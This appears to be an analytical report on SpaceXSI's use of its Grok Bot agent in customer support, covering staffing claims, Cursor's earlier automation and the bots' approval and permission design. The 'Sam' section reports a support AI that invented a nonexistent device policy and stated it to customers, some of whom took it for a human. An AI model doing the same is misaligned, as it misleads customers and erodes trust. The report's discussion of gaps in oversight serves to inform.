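# How SpaceXSI rebuilt its customer support around Grok Bot, and what the case shows about AI and support jobs

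## What did SpaceXSI announce?

SpaceXSI is the artificial intelligence (AI) division of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. It sells Grok Bot, a software agent that carries out office work, and also uses it to answer its own customers. In *How SpaceXSI is using Grok Bot to scale customer support*, a post on its website dated 22 September 2026, SpaceXSI (2026) reported that it had combined its support team with that of Cursor, a maker of programming software that SpaceX had bought less than six weeks before. The new team supported a much broader range of products and received 175% more tickets, but the company said it hired nobody to handle the increase. Without Grok Bot, it wrote, it "might have hired 200 additional people". It also put the cost of resolving a ticket as low as $0.20 to $0.30, compared with $1 to $4 for other AI support tools.

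Those 200 people are avoided hires, meaning workers the company says it would have hired without the AI. Unlike laid-off workers, they never appeared on the payroll, so even the company can only estimate their number.

### The companies and their names

SpaceXSI has had three names in 2026. It began the year as xAI, Musk's company behind the Grok language models, and SpaceX acquired it on 2 February (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). In early July, five months after the merger, it announced on X, the social network in the same division, that it was now SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). President Donald Trump had called for a shift from "artificial intelligence" to "Super Intelligence", and on 4 October Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following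 Trump directive*). The company spelled out the new name later that month in *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (SpaceXSI, 2026).

The division does much more than run a chatbot. SpaceXSI's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* lists its Colossus supercomputers, the Grok models, and applications including Grok Bot, Grok Build, Grok Imagine, Grok Voice and X. Its revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune's *Grok Bot is growing fast*. Much of that growth came from renting data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, so revenue is a poor guide to how many people ask for help.

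Cursor is both a product and the everyday name of the company that makes it, Anysphere. The product is an integrated development environment, a program for writing and testing code, with AI agents that generate, edit, review and reorganize code. Ehsan (2026) argues in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which company's AI model they used. Anysphere started in 2022. Roman Ugarte, who led growth at Cursor and then helped build Grok Bot, saw the company grow from 15 people to over 1,000 before the acquisition, according to the introduction to his interview in *How we built Grok Bot in a month* (Lenny's Newsletter). Hiring 200 more support workers would have increased that staff by nearly a fifth.

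In April 2026, SpaceX and Cursor agreed to work together on tools for coding and office work, and SpaceX obtained an option either to buy Cursor for $60 billion later that year or to pay $10 billion for the joint work, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy* (2026). SpaceX went public in June. Days later it told securities regulators that it would buy Cursor, according to Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* (2026). The deal closed on 14 August and made Anysphere, Cursor's developer, a wholly owned subsidiary.

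SpaceX paid in stock, using cash only in place of fractional shares. Based on the closing filing, Nordqvist counted about 391 million SpaceX shares for Anysphere's stock and vested stock units, or roughly 3% of the SpaceX shares then outstanding. The $60 billion is the agreed value of all of Anysphere's equity, including employee options and stock units that had not yet vested. That is about 23 times Cursor's annualized revenue from business customers, which was about $2.6 billion in June. Cursor therefore brought many paying companies that expect someone to answer when they write.

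Customers had reason to contact support that August. OpenAI, whose models many developers used inside Cursor, announced that it would cut the tool off and reversed the decision only in December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). We don't know how many tickets the announcement produced, but it came in the month when the two support teams began to merge.

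### Grok Bot and the vocabulary of support

Grok Bot is an AI agent, a program that uses other software to work through a task in many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers messages. Each customer's Bots have their own computer in the cloud. According to SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), they sign in to the email, browser and business applications that the customer already uses, and they come back when something needs approval. Because a Bot can operate a website through the screen, it can also work with services that offer no API (a connection built for other programs). InfoQ (2026) distinguished it on this basis from Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, agents used mainly for software development. The company first built Grok Bot for its own staff. According to Lenny's Newsletter, a small team took four weeks to get from the first line of code to a working internal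 product and three more to release it to the public. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* gives a starting price of $120 a month and describes Grok Bot as apparently the first product of xAI and Cursor combined. SpaceX President Gwynne Shotwell told analysts that it had 800,000 paid weekly users by early October, twice as many as in September.

Grok Bot is a separate product from Grok Voice, which answers the telephone at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The company says Grok Voice handles more than 15,000 support and sales calls a day (24/7 Wall St., *Grok Voice is handling 15,000 Starlink calls a day at production scale*, 2026). The September post is about the combined SpaceXSI and Cursor team, not Starlink.

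Suppose a Cursor subscriber finds two charges for the same month on a credit card and writes to the company. The support software opens a ticket, a record of the request from arrival to closure. Whoever handles it, person or bot, starts by reading the message, the customer's account and the payment history. Steps that change something, such as sending a reply, issuing the refund or marking the ticket closed, are called write actions. A company can let an AI read freely but require a person's permission for every write action.

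The company counts a resolution once the refund has gone out and the ticket closes as solved. If the AI cannmake sense of the payment history, it escalates the ticket to a person. Support also escalates to the engineers when it finds that a bug caused the double charge. The resolution rate is the share of incoming tickets that the AI closes as solved without a person. If 100 tickets arrive and the AI closes 60 of them alone, the rate is 60%.

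Companies differ, sometimes widely, in what they count as solved. A company that closes tickets after a few days of silence may well record a resolution both when a subscriber gets a refund and when one gives up after a useless reply.

### The order of events

The main dates all fall within four months of 2026.

- 11 August: SpaceXSI releases Grok Bot as an early beta, a test version open to paying subscribers.
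- 14 August: SpaceX completes the purchase of Cursor, and the two support teams begin to come together.
- 22 September: SpaceXSI dates its account of the support operation to this day.
- 28 September: The company introduces shared Grok Bots in SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026). A Team Bot gives a whole team the same files, tools and skills to draw on, while each person's conversations with it stay private.
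- 20 October: Bowie and Hopkinson (2026), in *Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents*, describe how the support team handles product failures. They use the name Support Bot for the Grok Bot that deals with customer-facing communication, and they report that another Bot closed 204 tickets in about 10 minutes on 18 September, after a support engineer had approved the batch.
- 2 November: The first full version arrives with SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026). Since the beta, the company writes, Bots have become easier to share, quicker in the browser, and able to offer to take on work before anyone asks.
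- About 30 November: Cursor becomes Grok Build. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, reported a rebuilt agent system along with the new name.

The September post does not quite fit this order, because SpaceXSI wrote that "we were preparing to launch" Grok Bot when Cursor joined, although the beta had opened three days earlier. SpaceXSI may have meant a wider release. Large companies could only join a waitlist in August and got access at the start of September, according to GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers* (2026), and Godwin (2026), in *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is in early beta*, still described a test version on 20 September. Or the support teams may have started planning together over the summer, before the purchase closed. The discrepancy matters a little for the ticket count because Grok Bot already had users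 on 14 August, and some of them were probably asking for help.

The post uses the name SpaceXSI throughout, but Musk did not announce that name until 4 October. The company's website still used the old name on 5 October, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026). The company must therefore have changed the post's text after the date shown at the top.

It has done the same with at least one other post. On 12 August, the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026), in *马斯克押注智能体再出招*, listed SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams as the three subscription plans that gave access to Grok Bot. The launch post is still dated 11 August but now also lists cheaper plans, which got access only later that month, as GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is here for more subscribers* (2026) reported. Updating a name or a list of plans is ordinary, but it leaves open whether the 175% and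 the 200 were in the text on 22 September or were added later. If they are original, they describe at most 39 days of work by the merged team.

### What kind of source the account is

The September post, published on SpaceXSI's own website, describes a product that the company sells. Parts of it are addressed to buyers. For example, the company compares its cost per ticket with the prices of other support tools and adds that the usage is "already included in your plan". SpaceXSI also has a sales page, *AI-powered customer support*, which offers agents for voice, chat and email and advertises a 60% reduction in time to first response and three times as many tickets per support worker.

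The post is also part of a campaign. Eleven days before the date on it, Sunil (2026), in *SpaceX AI team to livestream how it uses Grok to build businesses*, reported plans for a three-day broadcast about the company's own use of Grok, including in customer support. Other departments later published similar posts about their Bots. The sales team's appeared in October (Wang, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot*) and the accounting team's in November (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks (2026), in *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot*). Both posts have buttons for downloading the product and contacting the sales department. In the accounting post, too, staff write that Bots let them take on more work without adding people at the same rate.

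There appears to be no independent reporting on the support operation. Journalists have written about Grok Bot itself, and Osmonbekov's Fortune article is a useful check on its growth and costs, but she does not discuss the support team. SpaceX did not respond to her request for comment. The incident post of 20 October confirms that the support team uses Grok Bot, though it comes from the same company.

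The claims may still be true. SpaceXSI holds the ticket records and hiring plans, and hardly anyone outside the company could have produced the figures. SpaceX has also been a listed company since June, with legal duties of accuracy toward its investors, although a post about support tickets is very different from a securities filing. Some of the claims are easier to check than others. Regulatory filings confirm the purchase of Cursor and the day it closed. The company could count the rise in tickets, and an auditor could check it if SpaceXSI opened its records. The figure of 200 hires depends on what managers think they would have done in a year without Grok Bot, so even full access to the records might not be enough to verify it.

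## How automated was Cursor's support before Grok Bot?

Cursor's support relied on AI long before Grok Bot existed. In April 2025 an AI agent was already answering some customers by email, and by March 2026 the company's support engineers were using Cursor itself to investigate most of their cases. The share of customers' tickets that the AI closed alone is much less clear. The best-known figure, 80%, may describe tickets from Cursor's own employees.

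AI can answer customers itself or help an employee answer them. If a subscriber writes in about two charges for the same month, an AI that answers reads the message, looks up the payments and sends a reply without an employee needing to see the ticket. An AI that assists looks up the same payments and drafts a reply, which a support engineer checks before sending.

Cursor used AI both to answer tickets and to help people answer them, and the two uses affect staffing differently. When AI answers on its own, a company can handle many more tickets without adding people, but mistakes can reach customers because nobody reads the replies first. Every ticket still takes some of a person's time when AI only assists, so the team's capacity depends on how much faster each person works.

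### The "Sam" episode

In mid-April 2025, Cursor users noticed that the program logged them out when they switched devices, and some wrote to customer support. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that an email signed "Sam" described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The email presented "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, which took the wording from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Many software subscriptions limit the number of devices, so the explanation sounded plausible.

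Cursor had no such policy. Sam was an AI agent that had hallucinated it, and language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Amiram Shachar, chief executive of the security company Upwind, told Goldman that an AI without the right constraints will "confidently" fill gaps with unsupported information.

The story spread quickly among developers on Reddit and Hacker News. Michael Truell, Cursor's cofounder and chief executive, replied on Reddit that the policy did not exist. He attributed the email to an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", apologized for the confusion and said the company was looking into a bug that logged people out. eWeek reported that the company later traced the logouts to a security update, fixed the problem and began labeling replies written by AI. The logouts were therefore related to security, as Sam's email had said, but they were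 unintentional.

Truell's post is good evidence for most of this, since he had no reason to invent an embarrassing error. The cancellations are less certain. Goldman's article opens with "a wave of cancellations" but later mentions only reports of users cancelling, and Cursor did not respond to her request for comment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* also says the episode "reportedly" led to cancellations. Neither source gives a number. Any losses did not hold the company back for long, as its annual revenue rose from about $100 million that spring to more than $1 billion by November.

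The episode shows that in April 2025 Cursor let an AI reply to customers without a person reading the replies first. In the terms used earlier, the AI could take at least one write action on its own. Truell's phrase "front-line" also suggests that the bot received messages before the staff did. But one bad email can't show how many tickets the bot handled or how many it passed on to people.

The new labels addressed one complaint, that customers had mistaken Sam for a human. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote at the time that users hate "being tricked by a machine posing as a human". But labeling an AI's answer doesn't make it correct or mean that a person reviews it before the customer sees it.

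Another customer, Melanie Warrick, cofounder of the startup Fight Health Insurance, told Goldman that an error message in Cursor would not go away and that support sent her the same canned reply several times. She thought an AI had probably written it, and she stopped using the product. Depending on how Cursor counted resolutions, it could have recorded a ticket like hers as resolved.

### Whose tickets were the 80%?

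On 8 December 2025, Truell said at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco that Cursor had already automated about 80% of its support tickets, according to Nolan (2025) in *Cursor developed an internal AI Help Desk*.

Fortune has published two versions of that sentence. A few hours after the article appeared, its headline referred to employees' tickets, but its text referred to "customer support tickets". By the end of March 2026, Fortune had changed the text to "employee support tickets" without a note explaining the change. Anyone who read the early version would have thought that AI handled four out of five customer requests.

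Neither version quotes Truell's exact words, which would settle the matter. The article quotes him on related subjects, including a system that answers employees' questions about the company, but only paraphrases what he said about the 80% figure.

Both readings have some support. In both versions of the article, the next sentence says that Cursor had "also" built an "internal" AI system, which makes more sense if the tickets just mentioned came from outside the company. But the headline referred to employees from the start, and Fortune changed the text to match it. Somebody may have checked with Cursor, or an editor may just have noticed that the headline and the article didn't match.

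Cursor had an IT help desk for its own staff, covering things like passwords, software access and laptops. It ran on a product from another company, Console. According to *Five takeaways from our fireside chat with Cursor*, a Console marketing post from mid-2026, roughly 65–70% of Cursor's IT requests were automated, and more in some weeks. The IT team had only four people to support more than 1,000 employees. They had considered building one of their workflows in Cursor, but chose Console because it already had more information about the company's systems.

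A rate of 65–70% is close enough to 80% to make it believable that Truell was describing support for employees. He may have rounded up, quoted a good week, or included other departments, since about six of them were using Console by 2026. Plain, which made Cursor's customer ticketing software, advertises that another client, n8n, handles 60% of its tickets automatically, so a rate of 80% for Cursor's customers would have been high but not absurd.

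Truell seems somewhat more likely to have meant employees, because Fortune settled on that reading and a real help desk fits the description. Even if he meant customers, "automated" could include tickets the AI only helped with as well as those it closed alone. The 80% is therefore an unreliable baseline for judging how much Grok Bot added.

### One investigation, step by step

Cursor gave a much fuller account of its customer support the following spring. In *How technical support at Cursor uses Cursor*, Fisher and Hudson wrote that over 75% of the company's support interactions "run through Cursor itself" and that this had increased each support engineer's throughput 5 to 10 times. The post is undated, but Plushcap's list of Cursor's blog posts dates it to 3 March 2026, more than five months before the merger.

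Here Cursor is the tool the support engineer works in. Fisher and Hudson treat support as a research problem where gathering the right information is the slow part, and most of their post explains how they gather it in a single Cursor session. One of their examples is a customer who asks why a button is disabled.

The engineer starts with the code. In Cursor's mode for asking questions, the engineer describes the symptom, and the AI traces backward through the parts of the product that could cause it. The AI can search by meaning as well as by exact words. For the disabled button, the answer may involve the code that draws the screen, the rules on the company's servers and the documentation of how the button should behave. These are in separate repositories (stores of code), so the support team keeps them in one workspace.

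Next, the engineer can use Cursor to look up the customer's subscription tier, team settings and privacy settings. Cursor connects to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI programs to fetch information from outside tools. If the customer's plan doesn't include the feature behind the button, for instance, the investigation may be over within a minute.

If the account looks normal, the engineer checks the logs, which record what the software did. Cursor pulls them from Datadog, a monitoring service. The engineer wants to know whether the fault can be reproduced or has already passed, and whether it happened on the customer's computer, at the point where requests enter Cursor's servers, in the login system, or in another service Cursor depends on.

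Somebody has often seen the problem before, so the engineer has Cursor search old tickets and the company's Slack messages. Cursor starts with exact identifiers, such as an error message or a request number, and widens the search if that finds nothing. The most useful result is a recent thread that gives the problem's current status, a workaround and the name of the person dealing with it.

Then the engineer has to decide whether the product has a bug or is working as intended. Cursor retrieves the relevant runbook, an internal guide to handling a known type of problem, and the engineer compares it with the evidence. Sam's email got this question wrong in 2025, and an engineer who looked for the one-device policy would not have found it.

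If the problem is a bug, Cursor turns the collected evidence into a report in Linear, where the company's engineers track their work. If several customers have had the same problem, the documentation may be the cause. A support engineer can then mention Cursor in a Slack message, and an agent proposes a change to the help pages.

The team also runs several of these steps at once. It has set up four subagents, helper agents that each take one part of the job:

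- LogInvestigator searches the logs for the point of failure and the evidence for it.
- KnownIssueMiner looks through Slack and the internal guides for earlier cases and workarounds.
- TicketWriter arranges the evidence into a full report for the engineers.
- CustomerReplyDrafter writes the answer to the customer and leaves out internal details.

Cursor merges their work into a single output "that we review and send", Fisher and Hudson wrote. The AI does most of the reading and writing, but a person decides what to send. So the 75% is not a resolution rate and can't be used to confirm the 80%.

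### How much faster did the engineers work?

The claimed gain of 5 to 10 times is harder to assess because Fisher and Hudson give no ticket counts, no team size and no figures from before the change. Near the end of the post, they call the gain an estimate and put it at "as much as an order of magnitude" over traditional methods.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the 75%. Suppose each case used to take an engineer one hour. Even if the 75 cases in every 100 that now run through Cursor took no time, the other 25 would still take 25 hours. The engineer would handle four times as many cases as before, which is below the bottom of the range. If the 75 cases went ten times faster, they would take 7.5 hours, for a total of 32.5, and the engineer would handle about three times as many cases.

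The claim could still be true. "Over 75%" could mean 80%, which would raise the ceiling to five times. The remaining cases may be quick questions that never took an hour, or the claim may have been meant only for cases investigated in Cursor. A threefold gain would still be very large for any support team, but multiplying the size of the whole team by ten is not a sound way to estimate what it could do.

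People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Nolan's article on Truell's talk mentions a July 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit research group, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used tools such as Cursor and Claude but believed they had worked 20% faster. The study is a reason to prefer ticket counts to people's estimates, though it doesn't show that Cursor's support engineers slowed down, because it covered programming and the tools have improved enormously since.

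### The two teams before the merger

Both kinds of automation continued until SpaceX bought Cursor. In June 2026, Cursor was advertising for a *Director, Digital Support* to run its help center, forum and customer-facing AI agents. The director would decide where the agents work, what they may do and when they escalate, and would test changes on limited groups of customers first. Cursor wanted someone who had run this kind of AI in production, "not just pilots". The director would also arrange handoffs with a separate "human support organization".

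That organization was hiring too. Fisher and Hudson had called their team "small (but growing)" in March. Cursor's *Technical Support Engineer*, a job advertisement online in May, describes answering tickets and Slack messages, reproducing bugs and building automations. It calls these engineers "the first line of defense for our users", almost the same words Truell had used for a bot about a year earlier. The advertisement suggests that Cursor still needed more support staff despite its use of AI. It probably doesn't mean that Cursor had stopped using AI as the first responder, because job advertisements use such phrases loosely.

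SpaceXSI therefore added Grok Bot to a support operation that already had AI agents for customers, AI research tools for staff and connections between its main systems. It began by connecting Grok Bot to Plain and Linear, which Cursor's team already used. SpaceXSI would have had all of this without Grok Bot, so the fair comparison for the 200 avoided hires is a support team with Cursor's earlier tools. Such a team would have needed fewer new people than one without AI.

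SpaceXSI wrote that "our two customer support teams" began coming together in August, so the former xAI had its own support team. Far less is known about that team than about Cursor's, and both its size and how much of its work AI did are unknown. If it had automated little, some of the improvement after August may have come from extending Cursor's existing methods to xAI's products, which SpaceXSI could have done without Grok Bot.

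## What work did the bots take over, and how were they given authority?

By October 2026, SpaceXSI had Grok Bots writing to customers, watching the ticket queue for signs of a product failure and closing tickets in bulk. At first, a bot could investigate a ticket and leave a note for the support staff, but a person had to approve every write action. By mid-September, one support engineer was approving 204 tickets at once. It is less clear how often an ordinary reply or refund still needs a person's approval.

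### How a Grok Bot works

A user sets up a Grok Bot by naming it and describing its job in a chat message. The bot then works on a cloud computer with a browser, a command line and file storage. According to SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps*, this computer keeps its files and sign-ins between tasks and continues working when the user shuts their laptop.

Grok Bot's software picks a language model for each task, either SpaceXSI's own or another company's, and users can neither choose the model nor see which one it used, according to SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*. The same page mentions Anthropic's Opus 5.5. A Grok Bot therefore doesn't always run on Grok, and a bot that handled refunds well last week may be running on a different model today.

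A bot can operate other software through a plugin or the browser. A plugin connects directly to a service such as Slack or Linear, and SpaceXSI recommends using one when it exists because it is more reliable than clicking through a website. For other services, the bot uses the browser. A reviewer for Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, wanted a bot to watch the queue in Freshdesk, a ticketing service, but had no plugin for it. The reviewer signed in once in the bot's browser, and after that the bot checked for new tickets every fifteen minutes. This setup can break when a website changes its layout, logs the bot out or shows a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out).

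Users can save their passwords in a store called Vault or connect a password manager, and the software fills in the login without passing it to the model. When a site asks for a passkey or single sign-on, the user takes over the bot's computer for that step. Once signed in, the bot acts as the person whose account it is using. According to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security*, the bot can never have more access than that person, and the company can trace each action to a named employee. But the bot can have the same access, so if a support engineer can issue refunds, a bot signed in as that engineer can too, unless something else prevents it.

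Three further features make a bot useful for a repeated job:

- Memory holds preferences, lasting instructions and a log of past work. The bot saves these without asking first, although the owner or a manager of a Team Bot approves what it learns from teammates.
- A skill is a description of how to do a task, such as the steps for investigating a billing complaint. A user can write one, or record themselves doing the task in the browser for up to ten minutes and let the bot draft it.
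- A routine tells one bot when to do a task, either on a schedule or after an event such as a new message.

Memory can cause trouble in customer support because policies change. SpaceXSI's *Create and manage Bots* advises users to leave facts that change in their source system and have the bot look them up again before an important decision. A bot that stored an old refund rule could state it to a customer as confidently as Sam stated Cursor's nonexistent device policy.

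### One computer or several?

SpaceXSI has given contradictory accounts of whether each bot has its own computer. Its early September post, *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), says "Each Bot has its own computer," but the launch announcement three weeks earlier described the bots as sharing one. Cursor's help page, *Grok Bot*, includes both versions a few paragraphs apart.

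According to the detailed documentation, each user gets one cloud computer, and all of that user's bots share it. Every bot has its own screen, so several can work at the same time, but they use the same files, browser sessions and command-line credentials. Each user's computer is a separate virtual machine. Latent Space's reviewer described the same arrangement, and so did VelvetShark, a blogger who moved 67 everyday jobs to Grok Bot.

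According to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, a Team Bot in a private chat usually works on the computer of the person it is talking to. In a Slack channel or group chat, it uses its own computer.

Bots under one employee's account share logins, which limits how much a company can restrict each one. If SpaceXSI wanted one bot to look up payments and another to write to customers, with neither able to do both, it couldn't run them under the same account. SpaceXSI warns customers not to treat separate bots as a security boundary and suggests a separate user account for any job that needs its own credentials.

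The company launched Team Bots on 28 September, after its support team had started using several bots. The team must have either run them under ordinary accounts or used Team Bots before their release. If the bots belonged to one ordinary account, they shared all its logins, even if they had different names and job descriptions.

### How a bot gets permission

Before a bot acts, a feature called Auto Review uses a separate AI model to check the planned action. Most actions go ahead without interruption. When one needs consent, the bot shows the user a card with the details of the action, according to SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*. The user can allow it once, deny it, or choose "Always allow", which saves a rule that lets similar actions run automatically. Users can also write rules in plain English. For example, a rule requiring the bot to ask before sending any external email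 takes priority over one that lets it answer customers automatically.

An employee can give up an approval step with one click on "Always allow". SpaceXSI recommends "Allow once" for anything that involves accounts or money, but a support engineer who has just approved thirty identical refunds has an obvious incentive to choose "Always allow" and avoid approving the next one.

Auto Review also has gaps. It doesn't check changes to a bot's memory or most changes to its settings. By default, Team Bots run without it in chats where nobody is available to answer a card, as could easily happen when a bot works through tickets overnight. An administrator on the most expensive type of plan can turn it on for those chats. If a card does appear during background work, it expires after 30 minutes and the bot doesn't take the action. A refund that came up for approval at 3 a.m. might then wait until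 somebody restarted the task.

The product's designers wanted users to supervise less. They tried several ways of displaying the bot's computer and found that "the more prominent we made the computer", the more people watched it. They settled on a small icon and a side panel that the user can open. This makes sense for someone handing off errands, but oversight then depends more on approvals and later checks of the work.

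These details come from documentation dated November, so the version the support team used in August may have differed. Even so, requiring a person's approval for every write action was much stricter than the product's normal settings. It resembles the advice SpaceXSI now gives its customers, to start a new role with reading and drafting and to require approval for sending, purchasing and deleting.

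### From internal notes to customer replies

SpaceXSI called its rollout "a crawl, walk, run approach". An invented ticket illustrates what a bot could do at each stage. A subscriber, Maria, writes that her card shows two $20 charges for September and asks for a refund of one. Both charges are real. Maria has two accounts, each with its own subscription, because she forgot that she had once signed up with her work email address. A refund alone would not stop her being charged twice again in October.

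Once the support team had connected Grok Bot to Plain and Linear, the bot could read Maria's message and check whether the engineers knew of a billing fault. It would also need access to her payments to see what she had bought.

The team then had the bot act as though it owned tickets, but let it write only internal notes, which customers can't see. In Maria's case, the bot finds two equal charges on one card and concludes that the system billed her twice. It writes a note, which Maria never sees, proposing a $20 refund and including a draft apology. A support engineer reads the note, looks at the accounts and discovers that the second charge was for her second subscription. The engineer asks Maria which account she wants to keep, cancels the other one and refunds the charge.

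SpaceXSI could have enforced the restriction by telling the bot to write only notes, but a language model can misinterpret an instruction or stop following it. A rule in Auto Review would be stronger, though it also relies on a model's judgment. The safest method is to sign the bot in to Plain with an account that has no permission to send messages, because then the bot can't send one even by mistake. Internal notes are strictly write actions too, since they change the ticket's record. People may have approved them as well, or the team may have let the bot write them without approval.

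Working this way let the team test the bot on real tickets without exposing customers to its mistakes. Real tickets are a better test than made-up questions because customers leave out important facts, misunderstand their own problems and ask about several things at once. But Maria never replies to the bot's draft, so the team can't see how the bot would handle her second message. An engineer who reads a plausible note before looking at the account may also accept its conclusion. To measure accuracy properly, the team would need some engineers to solve tickets before reading the bot's notes.

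As the results improved, SpaceXSI added traces and evaluations to every run. A trace is a step-by-step record of what the bot looked up and did. SpaceXSI said it used these records to find where a run had gone wrong and make an adjustment. For example, Maria's trace might show that the bot searched for payments by card and never checked whether both payments belonged to the same account. The team could then add that check to the bot's billing skill.

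An evaluation scores the run. Some checks are easy to automate, such as whether the proposed refund matches a real payment. Others need judgment, such as whether the reply answers the customer's question. A company can have people score those, which takes time, or use another model, which is cheaper but may repeat the first model's mistake. If the second model also mistook Maria's two charges for a billing error, it would score the wrong refund as correct.

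Grok Bot's standard recording feature would not be enough for this. It is off by default, and it lists actions and outcomes without the content of messages or the details the bot passed to each tool. It could show that the bot had opened a payment system, but not what the bot wrote to Maria. The support team's traces probably contained more.

Evaluating every run also helps because the underlying model can change without notice. A team that tested its bot thoroughly in August and then stopped checking could miss a change in September.

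A bot should handle many tickets well before it is given more authority. If it handles 100 randomly chosen tickets without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be nearly 3%. At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 tickets. For a team with 5,000 tickets a week, 3% would mean 150 customers with a serious problem each week. After 1,000 tickets without a serious mistake, the rate could still be about 0.3%, or 15 customers a week. The results SpaceXSI required before giving its bots more authority are unknown.

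VelvetShark's log gives some idea of how a Grok Bot performs without a specialist team behind it. Of the 67 jobs over five days, the bots finished 40 without help and 14 after the blogger stepped in. Another 5 were partly done, and 8 failed or were cancelled. These weren't support tickets, and one user's jobs are a small sample. SpaceXSI's staff also knew the product far better and could adjust the bot after each error. Still, the blogger's bots finished about 60% of jobs unaided, which makes it understandable that the company didn't begin by letting bots write to customers.

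By 20 October, when Bowie and Hopkinson described Support Bot's role, at least that bot was no longer limited to internal notes. If Maria wrote in now, Support Bot could ask her whether she recognized the second email address and explain how to close the account.

Even if the bot handles communication, a person might still approve each reply. SpaceXSI might let the bot answer simple questions but require approval for refunds, or it might let the bot issue refunds up to a certain amount without approval. These arrangements would need very different numbers of staff. A person who approves Maria's reply still has to understand her case, which may take nearly as long as the rest of the work if the bot has already gathered the facts. Skipping approval saves that time, but nobody catches a wrong reply before the customer receives it.

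### Work beyond single tickets

When a product breaks, customers often write in before the company's own monitoring raises an alarm. A bot called IncidentWatch looks across incoming tickets for a sudden rise in similar complaints and alerts the support team when it finds one.

A language model is well suited to identifying similar complaints. One customer writes "can't log in", another says the program keeps forgetting them, and a third pastes an error code. A search for a fixed phrase would miss some of these, but a model can recognize that they may describe the same fault.

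The harder part is deciding how many complaints make an incident. Suppose a company sorts its tickets into 50 kinds of problem and averages two tickets an hour of each kind. If the tickets arrive independently, six or more of one kind will arrive in about 1.7% of hours. With 50 kinds checked every hour, there are 1,200 counts a day, so an alert set at six would go off about 20 times a day by coincidence. Raising the threshold to ten would cut that to about one false alarm every 18 days, but the team would hear about real failures later. SpaceXSI's actual thresholds are unknown, and a bot that reads the tickets can use their content as well as their number.

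IncidentWatch needs little authority to do this, because it only reads tickets and reports what it finds to employees. Customers don't get a wrong answer if it raises a false alarm or misses an incident. A false alarm wastes some of the employees' time, and after a miss the team still has its older monitoring.

SpaceXSI also uses Grok Bot to "understand and improve" the support operation. For example, a bot could read a month of tickets and find that a hundred customers had misunderstood the same sentence on the pricing page. Fixing that sentence would prevent future tickets. Cursor's support team already had an agent that proposed changes to the help pages. The bot mostly reads in this kind of work, and the risk arises if managers act on its summary without checking the tickets behind it.

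Billing Support Bot is one of five Team Bots in the accounting department, which has given each its own job. Bains and colleagues show all five on the department's organization chart. Billing Support Bot and Billing Bot, which checks contracts and produces invoices, both report to the Billing Lead. Provisioning Bot opens and closes customer accounts, and the other two bots handle payments and collections. Because the department works from contracts and invoices, these bots seem to serve mainly business customers, and Maria's ticket might never reach them. The division of work between Support Bot and Billing Support Bot is unclear.

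The accounting bots work on their own and involve a person when something needs judgment or approval. A company can list in advance which actions need approval, such as any refund above $100. Cases that need judgment are much harder to list, so the bot has to recognize them itself. This works well for problems that look difficult, but the bot is likely to miss those that only look easy. Maria's request, for example, looked like a routine refund, and a bot that misunderstood it would have had no reason to ask for help.

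### 204 tickets in ten minutes

IncidentSweep runs at the end of an incident, once the company has an answer to give. It finds the tickets the failure caused and closes them together after a person has approved the batch. In the sweep of 18 September that Bowie and Hopkinson describe, a support engineer approved all 204 tickets as one batch, and the whole job took roughly ten minutes.

Without the bot, staff could have replied to each customer separately or used a bulk macro, which sends a prepared message to every ticket in a selected group. Separate replies would plausibly have taken several hours, since 204 replies at a minute each take almost three and a half hours. A macro would have been fast, but it would have given staff much less control over who received the message. If they had selected every ticket that mentioned logging in, they would also have reached people who had simply forgotten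 their password.

IncidentSweep's advantage over a macro is that a model can read each ticket before including it. The engineer had ten minutes for 204 tickets, or about three seconds each, which is enough to glance at a subject line but not to read a message and compare it with the customer's account. Unless the engineer had read the tickets earlier in the incident, they must have approved the rule for choosing them or looked at a sample.

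That is still a useful check. The engineer can confirm that the fault is fixed, that the message describes it correctly and that the size of the batch is plausible. If the failure affected about 50 people and the bot has selected 204 tickets, something is wrong. One person reading one message carefully may do better than several tired people writing 204 replies. This kind of review could also have caught Sam's invented policy, because an engineer would have seen the explanation before any customer did and could have asked where it came from.

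Batch approval is much worse at catching a single ticket that doesn't belong. During a login failure, a customer might write that they can't sign in and were also charged twice. IncidentSweep could correctly connect the ticket with the failure, tell the customer that signing in works again and close it. The message would be accurate, but the customer would still be waiting for a refund. Another customer might be unable to sign in for a different reason, such as a suspended account, and still be locked out after the fix.

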